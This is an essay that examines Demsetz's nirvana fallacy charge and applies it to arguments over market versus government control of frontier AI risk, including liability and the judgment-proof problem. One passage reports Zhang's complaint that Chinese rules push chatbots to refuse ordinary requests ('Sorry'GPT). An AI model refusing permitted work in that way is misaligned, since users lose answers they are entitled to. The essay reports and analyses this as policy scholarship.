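# The nirvana fallacy charge in arguments over market versus government handling of AI risk

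## What Demsetz objected to, and what the charge can show

The nirvana fallacy is the mistake of concluding that a real institution should be replaced because it falls short of an ideal, without examining the real replacement. The American economist Harold Demsetz described it in 1969, in an argument with another economist, Kenneth Arrow, over whether private firms spend enough on research. Critics of AI regulation now bring the charge against people who want governments to control how companies train and release the most capable models. Advocates of regulation answer that they have compared real markets with real governments, and that markets do far worse when a harm is too large for a firm to pay for, an insurer to cover or anyone to undo. Demsetz's dispute with Arrow is a good case for examining what the charge can establish in general, and therefore in the AI debate, partly because their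 dispute was also about missing insurance.

### Four terms

Market failure means that voluntary exchange produces an inefficient outcome. Economists, following Vilfredo Pareto, call an allocation of goods efficient when no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. *The Organization of Economic Activity* (Arrow 1969) sets out the theorem that voluntary exchange leads to an efficient allocation if people can trade everything that affects their welfare, at prices that everyone knows and no one can dictate. Many things that matter to people, such as clean air, have no such market, so the theorem does not guarantee that their allocation is efficient.

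An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that produces it, such as factory soot on the neighbours' houses. Demsetz (1967), in *Toward a Theory of Property Rights*, used the term more narrowly, counting a side effect as an externality only when making the parties take account of it would cost more than it is worth. This definition already contains much of his disagreement with Arrow, because it implies that people may do best to leave an externality alone.

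Government failure is a public intervention that makes things worse, or costs more than its benefits are worth, because of officials' incentives, information or powers. The blog post *Demsetz on Comparative Institutions* (2015) reports that 23 popular introductory textbooks mention market failure, on average, more than five times for each mention of government failure. This is a crude measure of coverage, since a book can discuss lobbying or bad regulation without using the phrase "government failure".

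Public choice studies politics on the assumption that voters, politicians and officials respond to incentives as people in markets do. Much of the theory of government failure comes from it. The field was still young in 1969, when Arrow mentioned it with some hope but cautioned that people face radically different conditions when they vote and when they buy.

### Arrow on risk and invention

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, asked how well perfect competition would allocate resources to invention. He began with an imaginary economy that handles risk perfectly. In that economy, a farmer who must plant wheat without knowing whether the rains will be good can sell "wheat if the rains are good" and "wheat if the rains are bad" as separate goods, each with its own price. Buyers pay now and receive wheat only if the weather they named arrives. Arrow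 called such goods commodity-options. Once the farmer has sold them, the weather no longer affects the farm's income. The farmer can then choose the most productive planting method, and people who mind risk less will carry the risk.

Real economies lack most of these markets. A firm that cannot pass on its risks will avoid some ventures that are worthwhile for society. Insurance and company shares partly make up for the missing markets, because both let people pay someone else to bear a risk. Arrow thought the allocation would be optimal if "insurance were available against any conceivable event".

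He then explained why insurance cannot be complete. A fire insurer will not cover a building's contents for more than they are worth, because the owner would then profit from a fire. Even a smaller policy weakens the owner's reasons to prevent a fire. People take less care when someone else bears part of the loss, which Arrow called the moral factor and economists now call moral hazard. The insurer often cannot tell bad luck from a bad decision. Coinsurance, in which the customer keeps a share of the risk, is a compromise that gives up some protection and some of the incentive to take care.

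Invention is especially hard to insure, because a policy that paid out whenever a research project failed would remove much of the reason to make the project succeed. A large corporation can in effect insure itself by running many small projects, but Arrow considered this an imperfect solution. He also described two problems unrelated to insurance. Knowledge costs little to pass on, so its ideal price is close to zero, and at that price the inventor earns almost nothing. Buyers also cannot judge what information is worth until they have it, and then they no longer need to pay for it.

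Arrow concluded that private firms, left to themselves, will spend too little on research and invention "as compared with an ideal". He wrote that an optimal allocation would require the government, or some other body not guided by profit and loss, to finance research.

### The grass is always greener

Demsetz (1969), in *Information and Efficiency*, objected to that last step. Hester Peirce, then a commissioner of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, noted in *Alligators in Nirvana* (2019) that Demsetz was willing to concede that a market economy does not allocate resources ideally. His complaint was that Arrow had compared the market with an ideal and then recommended government, which is not that ideal either. Demsetz called this the nirvana approach. He proposed instead the comparative institution approach, which chooses among arrangements that could exist, each with its own drawbacks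 and failures. The analyst can still use an ideal as a standard, estimating how far each real arrangement falls short of it and choosing the one that comes closest.

Demsetz thought the nirvana approach made people prone to three errors. He called one of them, the assumption that the state will do better, "the grass is always greener". Whether government finance would improve on private research, he wrote, "cannot be ascertained solely by examining the free enterprise solution". The line appears in *The Nirvana Approach*, a Fraser Institute book chapter that reproduces long passages of his article. Peirce repeats an illustration that the economist George Stigler is said to have used. The judge of a competition between two singers hears the first sing with some faults and gives the prize to the second without listening to her.

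This criticism is only partly fair to Arrow. In his final pages, he asks how a government would decide how much to spend on research and keep that spending efficient. He also raises the need to study officials' motives and reports an argument that governments are biased against risky projects. According to the Fraser Institute chapter, Demsetz acknowledged this discussion but objected that it never led Arrow to reconsider the verdict of inefficiency.

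A fuller hearing would have resembled a comment by C. J. Hitch, an economist at the RAND Corporation, that appeared with Arrow's paper. Before the Second World War, Hitch recalled, the US Army Air Corps invited companies to build prototype aircraft with their own money, flew them against each other and gave the winner a production contract, while the losers lost what they had invested. By the early 1960s the Air Force was choosing among drawings and covering the developer's costs. Companies therefore risked almost nothing and promised too much, and the Air Force tended to favour the most optimistic promise. Hitch considered the waste serious, but he observed that it did no good "simply to inveigh" against the contracts while nobody could propose a practical alternative, which is Demsetz's rule applied to a failing of government.

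### The free lunch

Arrow had treated the absence of markets for commodity-options as evidence that free enterprise adjusts badly to risk. Demsetz answered that markets cost something to run. If a market for shifting a risk would cost more than people gain from shifting it, an economy without that market is using its resources well. Calling the result "nonoptimal" assumes that the market would cost nothing to run.

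Demsetz had worked out the reasoning five years earlier in *The Exchange and Enforcement of Property Rights* (1964), where he argued that providing a market is itself a valuable and costly service, so efficiency can require doing without it. Suppose that spreading some risk more widely would be worth $10 million a year to everyone concerned, but that writing the contracts, checking what happened and enforcing payment would cost $12 million. Creating the market would leave people $2 million a year worse off. But if a government scheme could do the same job for $7 million, going without the cover would lose them $3 million a year. Demsetz's argument allows for that case, and he said that one must ask whether government can do the job at less cost than the market.

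Demsetz's own example, from 1964, was free parking at a shopping plaza. Drivers who buy nothing use spaces that shoppers pay for through the price of goods, so an economist might want a parking charge. The charge would reduce the number of spaces needed, but setting and collecting it might cost more than the saved land is worth. Demsetz therefore made a testable prediction that free parking should be more common in the suburbs, where land is cheap, than in town centres.

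Demsetz's admirers sometimes take his argument too far. The Fraser Institute chapter calls the absence of many commodity-options "a market success", because markets weed out services that cost more than they are worth. But Demsetz wrote "Let me suppose" before stating that the costs exceeded the gains. If they do, the absence is efficient. Without evidence that they do, inferring success from a missing market is as unjustified as inferring failure.

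### People could be different

The third error concerns moral hazard, the carelessness that insurance encourages. Arrow had described it as a reason why insurance stays incomplete and the allocation of risk stays imperfect. Demsetz replied, in passages that the Fraser Institute chapter quotes, that moral hazard is a cost of providing insurance, much as shirking is a cost of employing people whom the boss cannot always watch. Mining companies leave some iron ore in the ground because it is too expensive to bring up, and nobody calls mining inefficient for that. Some risks may likewise go uninsured because the carelessness would cost too much. Objecting that insurance would be complete if people stayed careful amounts to wishing that people were different.

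The original example of the nirvana fallacy was a gap in insurance, which matters for the later argument over AI risks that insurers decline to cover. But the iron ore comparison has a limit. Demsetz called going without cover self-insurance, and the term fits an inventor or a mine owner who declines a policy and then bears the loss. When the loss would fall on strangers who never chose to go without cover, an uninsured risk looks more like the soot on the neighbours' houses than ore in the ground. Whether the person creating the risk has reason to take care is then a separate question, which the argument about moral hazard leaves open.

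Demsetz applied the same realism to the state. He allowed that a government might be neutral towards risk where private investors are timid, but he wanted this shown. "Government is a group of people", in a phrase of his that Peirce quotes, and its members probably dislike risk about as much as anyone else and dislike political risk a good deal more. His example was the postal service, where improvements seemed technically possible and economically promising. Politicians held back because the changes might put postal workers out of a job and lose the politicians votes. The example is only suggestive, because it shows caution in one service, and research funding might attract a different sort of official or face less pressure from voters.

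### What follows if the charge succeeds

The inference that Demsetz attacked runs from "the market is imperfect" to "the state should act". Write L for the loss that an arrangement causes relative to the ideal. Showing that L(market) is greater than zero establishes the imperfection. A recommendation to hand the matter to the state needs more:

L(state) + cost of changing over < L(market)

A critic who shows that nobody has estimated the left-hand side defeats the argument for intervention as it stands, but doesn't show that the inequality is false. That would also take an estimate, which might favour the state. Demsetz made this point about whether some arrangement could deal with risk and moral hazard better than the market does. "There may well be such an arrangement", he wrote in a passage quoted by *Demsetz on Comparative Institutions*, but Arrow had not demonstrated one, so Arrow's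 verdict "certainly is premature".

Concluding from this that the state should stay out requires a rule for cases where the comparison is missing or close. Peirce openly adopts one from the political theorist Anthony de Jasay, that people are free to act unless someone gives a good reason against it, so regulators carry the burden of proof. This principle, which many people will find attractive, is about liberty and does not follow from anything in Demsetz's article. Even with this rule, Peirce accepts that a government solution will be the best choice in some cases.

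Demsetz himself leaned toward markets because of how he read the evidence. Near the end of the article, he argued that one can recommend abolishing a legal monopoly with some confidence, because governments are able to do it and market competition operates "in fairly predictable ways". He was less confident in proposals to replace the market in order to deal with moral hazard, because they remove neither the moral hazard nor the cost of negotiation, and their supporters could not yet predict how the government body would behave. This contrast fits his wider work. Econlib's short biography, *Harold Demsetz*, describes his view that the monopolies worth worrying about came from regulation that shut new firms out, as when the Civil Aeronautics Board restricted new airlines. But the predictability of competition and of officials will vary from one industry to another, so anyone who relies on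 the contrast in a new field has to show that it holds there.

The charge also doesn't apply to anyone who has made the comparison. Arrow comes close to making it, in principle, in his 1969 paper. He treats the failure of the conditions for efficient markets as a reason to *consider* alternatives, and says that a government's instruments are also scarce, so the best available result may be second-best. He describes market failure as a matter of degree that depends on the costs of transacting under each system. He adds that collective action need not come from government, since social norms can also make up for what markets do badly, though they have drawbacks of their own. By then, he and Demsetz disagreed more about how much evidence a recommendation needs than about method.

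### Demsetz's own paper on property

The legal scholar Daniel Cole wrote in a 2013 article, *The Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, that Demsetz's 1967 paper on property rights "exemplifies perfectly" the approach Demsetz condemned two years later. The 1967 paper compared land that everyone may use with privately owned land. On common land each hunter takes too much game, because others bear part of the loss. The hunters could agree on limits, but with so many people the bargaining and policing would be expensive, and Demsetz judged private ownership better. Cole objected that Demsetz carefully examined the cost of regulating the commons but never estimated the cost of converting it to private property.

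The text supports much of this. In the theoretical argument, Demsetz distributes the titles ("let us initially distribute private titles to land randomly among existing individuals") without counting the cost of surveying plots, settling disputes or enforcing the titles. He also says that he will not examine state ownership in detail. The historical half of the paper is more careful, because it compares the gains from enclosure with its costs. He explains why private hunting grounds developed among the Montagnais around Quebec, where the fur trade had made forest animals valuable and the animals stayed within small territories, but not on the southwestern plains, where the herds wandered and fencing them in would have cost too much. He grants that private owners will still harm one another, for example by damming a stream, but argues that they can settle these problems at lower cost because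 fewer people have to agree. "Perfectly" is therefore too strong, though Cole is right that the case for private titles leaves out a cost that the case against the regulated commons includes.

Cole adds that Demsetz's conclusion may still be correct but that the analysis is not enough to support it, which is what Demsetz had said about Arrow. Either political side can therefore make the error. A writer who lists the failings of regulatory agencies and concludes that firms should be left to themselves has also examined only one of the alternatives. Assuming that firms reliably take care, or that courts reliably make them pay damages, can be as unrealistic as assuming that officials are selfless.

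When both camps argue this way, Cole writes, market failures lead to government solutions, these fail in turn, people call for market solutions, and the cycle repeats. Courts can also be the proposed solution. Richard Epstein wanted judges to compensate landowners far more often for losses caused by regulation. Cole reports the legal scholar Neil Komesar's reply that the courts could handle only a small fraction of the claims, and that most owners might do better with a flawed legislature than with an overloaded judiciary. Ronald Coase, whose work on transaction costs Demsetz built on, had made the general point in 1964 that people choose between "social arrangements which are all more or less failures".

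Cole's remedy is to compare the expected costs of the proposed arrangement with the observed costs of the present one. People can count an existing market's failures, but they can only forecast a new agency's, and its supporters and opponents will forecast them differently. The reverse is true when the proposal is to abolish an agency and let a market take over.

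## How each side brings the charge over AI

### Three old errors in AI policy

Jiawei Zhang, a legal scholar at Berkeley and the Technical University of Munich, applies Demsetz's argument to AI in *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025). Zhang finds each of the three errors in proposals for new rules.

Zhang applies the label "the grass is always greener" to researchers who want governments to license AI developers in advance, audit them, or run regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test products under official supervision. He writes that these researchers describe the profit motive but neglect the weaknesses of the state. In his view, they still have to explain why officials would control the risk better than companies, when officials know less about the technology, handle information poorly and react slowly. He sees the same mistake among people who call for human oversight of AI decisions and list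 the failings of machines without examining the human supervisors.

Zhang's example of a supposed free lunch is Article 4 of China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI. It lists kinds of output that a chatbot must not produce and, as he reads it, any lapse is a violation. Companies protect themselves by making the chatbot refuse, which turns ChatGPT into what he calls "Sorry"GPT. Users lose answers they wanted, and Zhang thinks the drafters did not realise this, but he gives no evidence of what they considered. A government that puts a high value on controlling speech may have foreseen the loss and accepted it. In that case, the rule could still be bad for users, but nobody need have believed in a free lunch.

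The third error, wishing that people were different, appears in proposals to give AI duties that people don't meet themselves. Sandra Wachter and two co-authors have proposed a legal duty of truthfulness for language models to remedy what they call careless speech. Zhang replies that the models repeat what people write, and people have always written carelessly. He makes a similar complaint about rules that require an AI system to explain its decisions in full, because human decision-makers need only give plausible reasons, which may not be their real ones.

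This objection is strong when a machine takes over a task from a person and makes fewer mistakes. It is weaker when the machine changes the scale of the harm, for instance when one chatbot repeats the same false medical claim to millions of people. A stricter standard may then do more good than harm, and someone can propose it without assuming that people are flawless. Zhang allows for this, since he asks regulators to work out how AI magnifies existing risks.

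Zhang also says that he is criticising ways of thinking, not the conclusion of any specific proposal. Most of his examples are everyday harms such as bias, misinformation, leaked data and opaque decisions, and he does not discuss engineered epidemics or AI systems that escape human control. His discussion of licensing and audits is the most relevant to frontier developers, but he quotes nobody there who assumes a capable and well-meaning state. His sources on the weaknesses of government include an article by Neel Guha and colleagues on whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing are technically and institutionally feasible, so some legal scholars had already begun the comparison that he says is missing.

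### Governments as stewards of the largest risks

In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, the blogger Maxwell Tabarrok (2024) extends the argument to catastrophic risks. He separates misuse, in which people use AI to do harm, from misalignment, in which AI systems act on their own against human interests. He thinks governments are poor stewards of both.

He argues from public choice theory. The harm from an existential risk, one that threatens humanity's survival, falls almost entirely outside any one country's borders and after any current politician's term. He therefore expects governments to ignore it, as he says they ignore the burden of public debt on future generations and the damage from the fossil fuels they subsidise. Governments do reward military advantage and favours to small, well-organised groups. His main precedent is nuclear technology, which states regulated strictly, holding back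 civilian power while still building weapons. He expects AI regulation to slow the useful applications while armies continue with the dangerous ones.

Tabarrok adds that even successful lobbying can backfire. American environmentalists won powerful laws in the 1970s, including the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires reviews before construction projects. Tabarrok says the act now has exemptions for oil, gas and highways but none for solar farms, wind farms or high-speed rail. He sees early signs of the same problem with AI. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal read out a warning by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that superhuman AI might end humanity, and suggested that Altman may have had jobs in mind.

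In the post, Tabarrok comes close to restating Demsetz's rule when he writes that the danger AI companies create "is not enough to support greater government involvement". But he names only politicians and Altman, and does not identify any advocate of regulation who assumes the state is a neutral guardian of the public. He also completes only half of the comparison. He grants that private incentives are "far from perfect" and that competition may push progress too fast, then spends the rest of the post on governments. He writes a good deal about how the state might fail and very little about how much harm unregulated firms would do, though the title's claim that regulation is unsafe depends on both.

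In *Rules for Robots*, James Broughel, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, gives a fuller method. He adapts the procedure US agencies are supposed to follow when they write rules. Officials show that a problem exists and find its cause, define the outcome they want, then list the alternatives and rank them. The list must include doing nothing, which serves as the baseline, and repealing old rules that may have caused the problem. For self-driving cars, he lists nine options, including an industry safety body, liability for accidents, a public database of incidents and compulsory testing. He complains that regulators often analyse only the option they have already chosen.

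One of his ways of ranking the options, risk-risk analysis, compares the dangers a rule removes with those it creates. By some estimates, regulation of genetically modified crops caused a delay of up to ten years for a rice that supplies vitamin A to people who lack it. A pause in AI research could likewise stop careful companies while hostile states and criminals continued.

The opponents Broughel names include two senators who proposed licences for advanced AI, the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has discussed global surveillance as a protection against dangerous technologies. Broughel's main complaint is that such proposals are vague and lack evidence, which is a different fault from assuming an ideal state. He does consider how licensing works in practice, pointing to studies which find that occupational licences keep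 competitors out and often do little to improve quality or safety. This is the kind of evidence Demsetz asked for, although findings about crowded trades may not apply to a handful of frontier developers.

His case for making resilience the default is less convincing. He sets out eight scenarios for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, an AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of activities, and asks whether prevention through regulation or resilience through markets works better in each. He finds that resilience works better in four and that prevention is never clearly better, so he concludes that resilience "should be the default". But in two of those four scenarios AGI is impossible or harmless, and in the other two no policy can achieve the desired result. In the remaining four, where there is a danger and something could be done about it, his verdict is "prevention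 or resilience". Counting scenarios also gives each the same weight, regardless of how likely it is or how many people would die in it.

Broughel accepts strict oversight where harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, and gives the example of software that would make it easy to produce dangerous pathogens. He is wary of extending this to remote possibilities of human extinction, which he says can make any cost look justified. He therefore favours markets unless strong evidence supports regulation, and much of his disagreement with advocates of regulation is about how strong the evidence already is.

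### The replies to Tabarrok

Tabarrok's post drew long discussions on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two sites where people who worry about AI risk debate policy. The most popular reply on LessWrong came from Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI. He was frustrated that Tabarrok explained the flaws of government to people who already knew them. He said those people argue that regulation often goes wrong but "worlds that don't regulate AGI are even more doomed".

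Other writing supports him about what advocates know. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, who want governments to prepare for very powerful AI, concede that governments "have historically been terrible" at predicting technology and that overregulation of nuclear power probably caused many deaths through air pollution. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), a paper on assessing AI policies, includes George Stigler's theory that regulation predictably serves the regulated industry (regulatory capture). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #132 Part 2*, mocks an article in which the head of the libertarian Cato Institute opposes AI regulation, but grants that Cato's usual arguments are mostly correct in most contexts.

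People can know that governments fail without having estimated how they would fail at handling AI. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, answered Kokotajlo that he had seen hardly any writing on how capture might *raise* the risk from AI. He said a government could use its control of AI to establish a totalitarian state, or could take over the technical work of making AI safe and do it worse than the companies. Another commenter, Orpheus16, said that nearly all the serious policy people they spoke to had considered such dangers. Ngo agreed that these people could name the dangers, but said he had meant papers, talks or at least blog posts.

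A few posts criticise AI regulation. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* tells four short stories. In one, a safety researcher suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities, but an outdated rule requires her to spend her time fixing its trouble recognising faces with tattoos and piercings. In another, officials approve huge computing runs for defence contractors and refuse a harmless experiment on how models work. The author offers the stories as patterns and doesn't claim that any of them will happen. They show how regulation could make things worse, but not how often it would. In *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum shared an essay by Cochrane, an economist, and felt that advocates too seldom answered criticism of the regulatory state.

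Ngo also rejected the form of Kokotajlo's argument. Borrowing a thought from the researcher Scott Garrabrant, he said that people who think everything is doomed should try not to break anything, because their best hope is that they are wrong. Kokotajlo compared regulation to surgery, which often goes badly but is still right for a patient who would probably die without it. Surgeons have survival figures for patients with and without the operation, but nobody has such figures for AI, so views of regulation depend on personal estimates of the risk. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 80 per cent may accept a rule that creates a 5 per cent danger of its own, because the rule could reduce the risk by much more than that. Someone who puts the chance at 10 per cent would gain far less from the same rule while facing the same added danger.

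The commenter cousin_it challenged the market side of Tabarrok's comparison, asking why, if governments fail because they look no further than their borders and the next election, we should trust firms that look no further than the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that firms take better account of future costs because the price of an asset reflects what it will earn later. A farmer about to retire could exhaust the soil in the last season but would then get less for the farm, while a politician about to leave office has no comparable asset to sell.

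This is an advantage of private ownership, but it covers only costs that the next owner will bear. Suppose that exhausting the soil adds $50,000 to the last harvest and takes $200,000 off the sale price. The farmer will leave the soil alone. Now suppose that heavy pumping also adds $50,000 to the harvest and leaves the farm unharmed, but does $500,000 of damage to the neighbours' wells, and that no court will make anyone pay for it. The farmer will pump, because the damage does not lower the farm's sale price.

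Extinction is an extreme case of the second kind. A 1 per cent chance that everyone dies is also a 1 per cent chance that a company's shares become worthless, so it should lower their expected value by about 1 per cent. A plan that raises expected profits by 2 per cent more than makes up for that, because the share price reflects only the shareholders' lost profits and not the loss of everyone's lives. An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, observes that nobody could hold a developer liable after human extinction. The same expert points out that other companies' recklessness endangers each AI company's staff, which would give the staff a reason to want rules that bind every company.

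Tabarrok accepted that firms' incentives are badly misaligned in important ways, but said the question was whether government could improve them. Cousin_it thought Tabarrok's view of politicians led to implausible conclusions. If politicians cared only for themselves, they would sell every decision to the highest bidder, and democracy would be pointless. Cousin_it argued that voters do have interests that last beyond a term of office.

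On the Effective Altruism Forum, the argument turned to particular rules. The commenter tlevin said Tabarrok had shown only that governments will regulate AI badly *by default*, which doesn't make it harmful to campaign for a specific good rule. Tabarrok pointed again to the environmental laws, which campaigners had designed themselves. Tlevin replied that Tabarrok would have to show that such failures were more numerous, or more like AI, than successes such as the Clean Air Act and the bans on leaded petrol. Another commenter, Mjreard, said that people who campaigned for German solar research were not responsible for the rest of German energy policy, because the bad policies were coming anyway. Tabarrok called this fair, but repeated that fear of AI can be used to support other, worse rules.

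Kokotajlo likewise said that he did not want more regulation in general. At a minimum, he wanted companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do and to publish their reasons for thinking them safe. At the other extreme, he suggested a single United Nations project in which member states would vote on each major training run. He liked a complete pause partly because a simple rule is harder for companies to capture than a complicated one. Here he briefly compared real institutions. He did not similarly consider how the member states would vote, so Demsetz's objection has more force against the United Nations proposal.

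### The charge turned round

A market advocate commits the same fallacy by rejecting real regulation in favour of an ideal market, where courts make firms pay in full for the harm they cause, insurers cover every loss and customers can recognise a dangerous product.

Zhang comes close to this. He writes that AI companies under enough market pressure will make their systems safer "automatically, voluntarily, and continuously". He also says that self-regulation works especially well when users can see the improvement, as they can when a chatbot stops giving wrong answers. But the pressure is weakest for the harms that most worry advocates of regulation. Customers have little chance of noticing whether a chatbot would help a stranger make a pathogen, and most would lose nothing themselves until somebody made one.

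Courts need the same scrutiny. Abbott (2024) argues in *Should the Federal Government Regulate Artificial Intelligence?* against a comprehensive federal law, partly because AI is "already fully subject" to general criminal and civil law. His examples of enforcement include a Justice Department investigation into software that may have helped landlords fix rents. These examples show that existing law can reach some abuses, but whether it would deter a company from risking a disaster depends on whether victims could prove the cause and whether the company could pay.

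Insurers are supposed to encourage safety by charging careless firms more. One reader of the newsletter Hyperdimensional, commenting on the essay *Before Leviathan Wakes*, expects AI developers that are safe, and that others believe to be safe, to pay less for capital and insurance. The reader thinks this pressure improves developers' conduct more efficiently than any statute could. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, however, argues that insurers cannot price AI risks without clear standards of liability, and that setting those standards takes government action. If so, some of the discipline credited to the market depends on liability standards that the government has not finished setting.

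Critics can also compare a real rule unfavourably with an ideal one. The legal scholar Peter Salib, who is sceptical of AI regulation in general, noticed that some writers agreed that AI might cause mass casualties and that this called for targeted laws, but opposed each such law when it appeared. *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (Salib, 2025) names Kevin Frazier, Alan Rozenshtein and Dean Ball, who had criticised either California's SB-1047 or New York's RAISE Act and sometimes wanted a uniform federal law instead.

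As Salib describes it, the RAISE Act applied to companies that spent at least $100 million on training. They would have to publish a safety plan and take appropriate precautions against disasters that kill more than 100 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Frazier objected that terms such as "appropriate" were vague, that the state's attorney general had limited resources, that the fines might be too small for large companies and too large for small ones, and that there might be too few auditors. Salib answered that nearly every law has such faults. He argued that rejecting this one made sense only if the critics could describe a better law and had reason to expect Congress to pass it, and he saw little sign of either.

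Salib brings the charge more carefully than the other writers. He names his opponents, sets out the ideal they are using and compares the bill with what he thinks would happen without it. The weak point is his forecast that rejecting such bills would probably lead to a worse law or none. According to Winter and Bullock, California and New York had both passed laws by April 2026 requiring frontier developers to publish their policies on catastrophic risk, so California did get a law after SB-1047 failed. Supporters of that bill's duty to act reasonably may see California's transparency law as the worse outcome Salib predicted, while the bill's critics may see it as the better law they were waiting for.

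### A libertarian who accepts a bounded state

Ball, one of Salib's targets, has since explained which regulation he supports. He is an analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation and, according to his interviewer at 80,000 Hours, was the main staff writer of the White House's AI Action Plan. In *Before Leviathan Wakes* (2026), he writes that he opposes almost all AI regulation, including rules on algorithmic discrimination, pauses in development and taxes to protect jobs. He makes an exception for regulation aimed at catastrophic misuse, such as a crippling attack on hospitals or power plants by people using an advanced model. He leaves out the risk of AI itself turning on humanity, about which he is sceptical.

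Ball gives four reasons. Catastrophes are very bad, and defending the country is one of the main purposes of having a state. Developers have weak incentives to prevent catastrophes, since the damage could exceed everything a company owns. His fourth reason, which he thinks may be the most important, is that the state will step in anyway. National-security officials will not ignore a technology that others could use as a weapon against the United States, and Ball fears they will try to keep it for themselves. He accuses many libertarians of playing down the danger in the hope of keeping the state away, and thinks this will only delay its involvement a little.

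Tabarrok compared regulated firms with firms left alone. Ball doubts that governments will leave firms alone for long, so he instead compares a limited state role, agreed in advance, with a much larger one imposed in a crisis. Winter and Bullock similarly argue that opposition to any regulation usually rests on an unspoken doubt that AI will become very powerful, since hardly anyone would leave the private ownership of nuclear weapons to the market.

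Ball prefers to put private institutions between the state and frontier developers, a position he reached through public choice theory. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argued that one should judge a central AI regulator by what its staff, lobbyists and political overseers are likely to do, whatever its founders intend. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose a related scheme in which governments license private regulators and developers must buy regulatory services from one of them. Like Ball, they start from the limits of both state command and industry self-regulation.

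Kristian Stout (2026), another free-market writer, observes in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* that private verifiers would need licences, access to companies' systems, and powers to demand information and withdraw certificates, and that the state would have to back all of this. The companies would also be paying the people who judge them, as banks and other issuers paid the credit-rating agencies. Stout would rather have clear rules against particular misuses, some checks on who can use the most dangerous capabilities, and defensive AI spread widely through the economy. That alternative needs the same examination, since it relies on enforceable rules and on defences that spread faster than attacks. Stout claims only that it is aimed at the right target, not that it is obviously correct.

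Ball's argument also depends on two forecasts. The first, that the state will intervene whatever libertarians do, is plausible for a technology with military uses. The second is that a limited state role will stay limited. The reader who trusted insurers to discipline developers worried that even a light official review of new models might become full control under a later administration, and public choice theory gives reasons to take that worry seriously.

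### When the charge is fair

In the AI debate, Demsetz's objection is fair against someone who argues for replacing an arrangement only by showing that it falls short of an ideal, without explaining how the replacement would perform with the people, money and incentives it would really have. The critic should be able to quote the opponent arguing this way. A general remark that governments or markets are imperfect does not answer the objection, because the opponent's recommendation has to take that imperfection into account. A critic who recommends something else must also explain how it would perform under real conditions.

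Winter and Bullock's plan is hard to judge by this test. They want governments to hire experts, gather information and acquire flexible powers now, but to hold off on heavy regulation until the need for it is clear. They advise against detailed rules today because, they admit, governments have a poor record. But they also say that regulatory regimes are harder to change than people expect, and they would spend almost without limit to build government capacity. The case for their plan depends heavily on whether officials with new powers would wait for good evidence before using them, which is an empirical question about a real institution.

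## Why liability stops deterring when harm exceeds a firm's assets

Ball accepts some AI regulation partly because a catastrophe could cost more than everything the responsible company owns. A company can pay only what it has, whatever a court orders, so potential damages beyond that amount give it no further reason to take care. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. How much it weakens the case for leaving AI to markets and courts depends on how far the possible harm exceeds the company's assets, and on whether any achievable remedy would close that gap without unacceptable drawbacks.

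### Shavell's model

The standard account comes from Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A company spends x on care, which lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). Each further dollar lowers it by less than the one before. An accident would do harm H. Society does best when the company chooses the x that minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x) × H

Suppose the courts apply strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes however careful it was. A company with assets A can't pay more than A, so it minimises a different sum:

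x + p(x) × (the smaller of A and H)

If a company's assets are at least as large as the harm it might cause, it would have to pay for all of that harm, so liability gives it the right incentive. If its assets are smaller, the company acts as though the harm were only as large as its assets. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 treats an accident that brings a $100,000 liability exactly like one that brings a $30,000 liability.

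Ball's essay in Hyperdimensional imagines an attacker using an Anthropic model to do $5 trillion of damage, when Anthropic is worth $800 billion. A safety measure that cut the chance of this attack by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $5 billion to society (0.001 × $5 trillion) but only $0.8 billion to Anthropic's owners (0.001 × $800 billion). The company would adopt the measure if it cost $500 million but skip it if it cost $3 billion, even though society would gain a net $2 billion at that price.

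The owners gain 16 cents for every dollar of expected harm they prevent, which supports a milder claim than Ball's conclusion that companies have "little incentive" to avoid such disasters when doing so is costly. The 16-cent figure assumes that a court would hold the developer liable for what the attacker did. If the owners thought there was only an even chance of that, and feared no other loss, they would gain only 8 cents.

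In an invented example, a $5 trillion disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening without precautions, and each $1 billion spent on care removes about 63 per cent of the remaining chance. The best amount for society would be $3.9 billion, which would reduce the chance to 0.02 per cent. A company worth $800 billion would stop at $2.1 billion, leaving the chance at 0.125 per cent. It would spend more than half of the right amount, yet disaster would be about six times as likely. Care and expected harm together would cost $8.3 billion instead of $4.9 billion. The $3.4 billion difference is L(market), the market's loss in Demsetz's comparison, and a remedy that cost more than this would be worse than the problem.

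The judgment-proof problem also affects whether a company starts a dangerous project at all. Shavell describes an electricity company with $100 million that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, only because it can't lose more than it has. A developer could decide for the same reason to release a model whose expected harm exceeds its benefits.

Shavell found that carelessness is less of a problem under the negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it took less than due care. A company that takes due care avoids liability entirely, whereas under strict liability due care only makes liability less likely. In the invented example, a company worth $800 billion would still choose to be negligent, because due care costs $3.9 billion while skimping and risking bankruptcy has an expected cost of $3.1 billion. But a company worth $2 trillion would take due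 care, even though the harm is two and a half times what it owns. The result requires courts to know what due care is, which is hard when the companies themselves are still working out how to make their models safe.

### Which companies could pay

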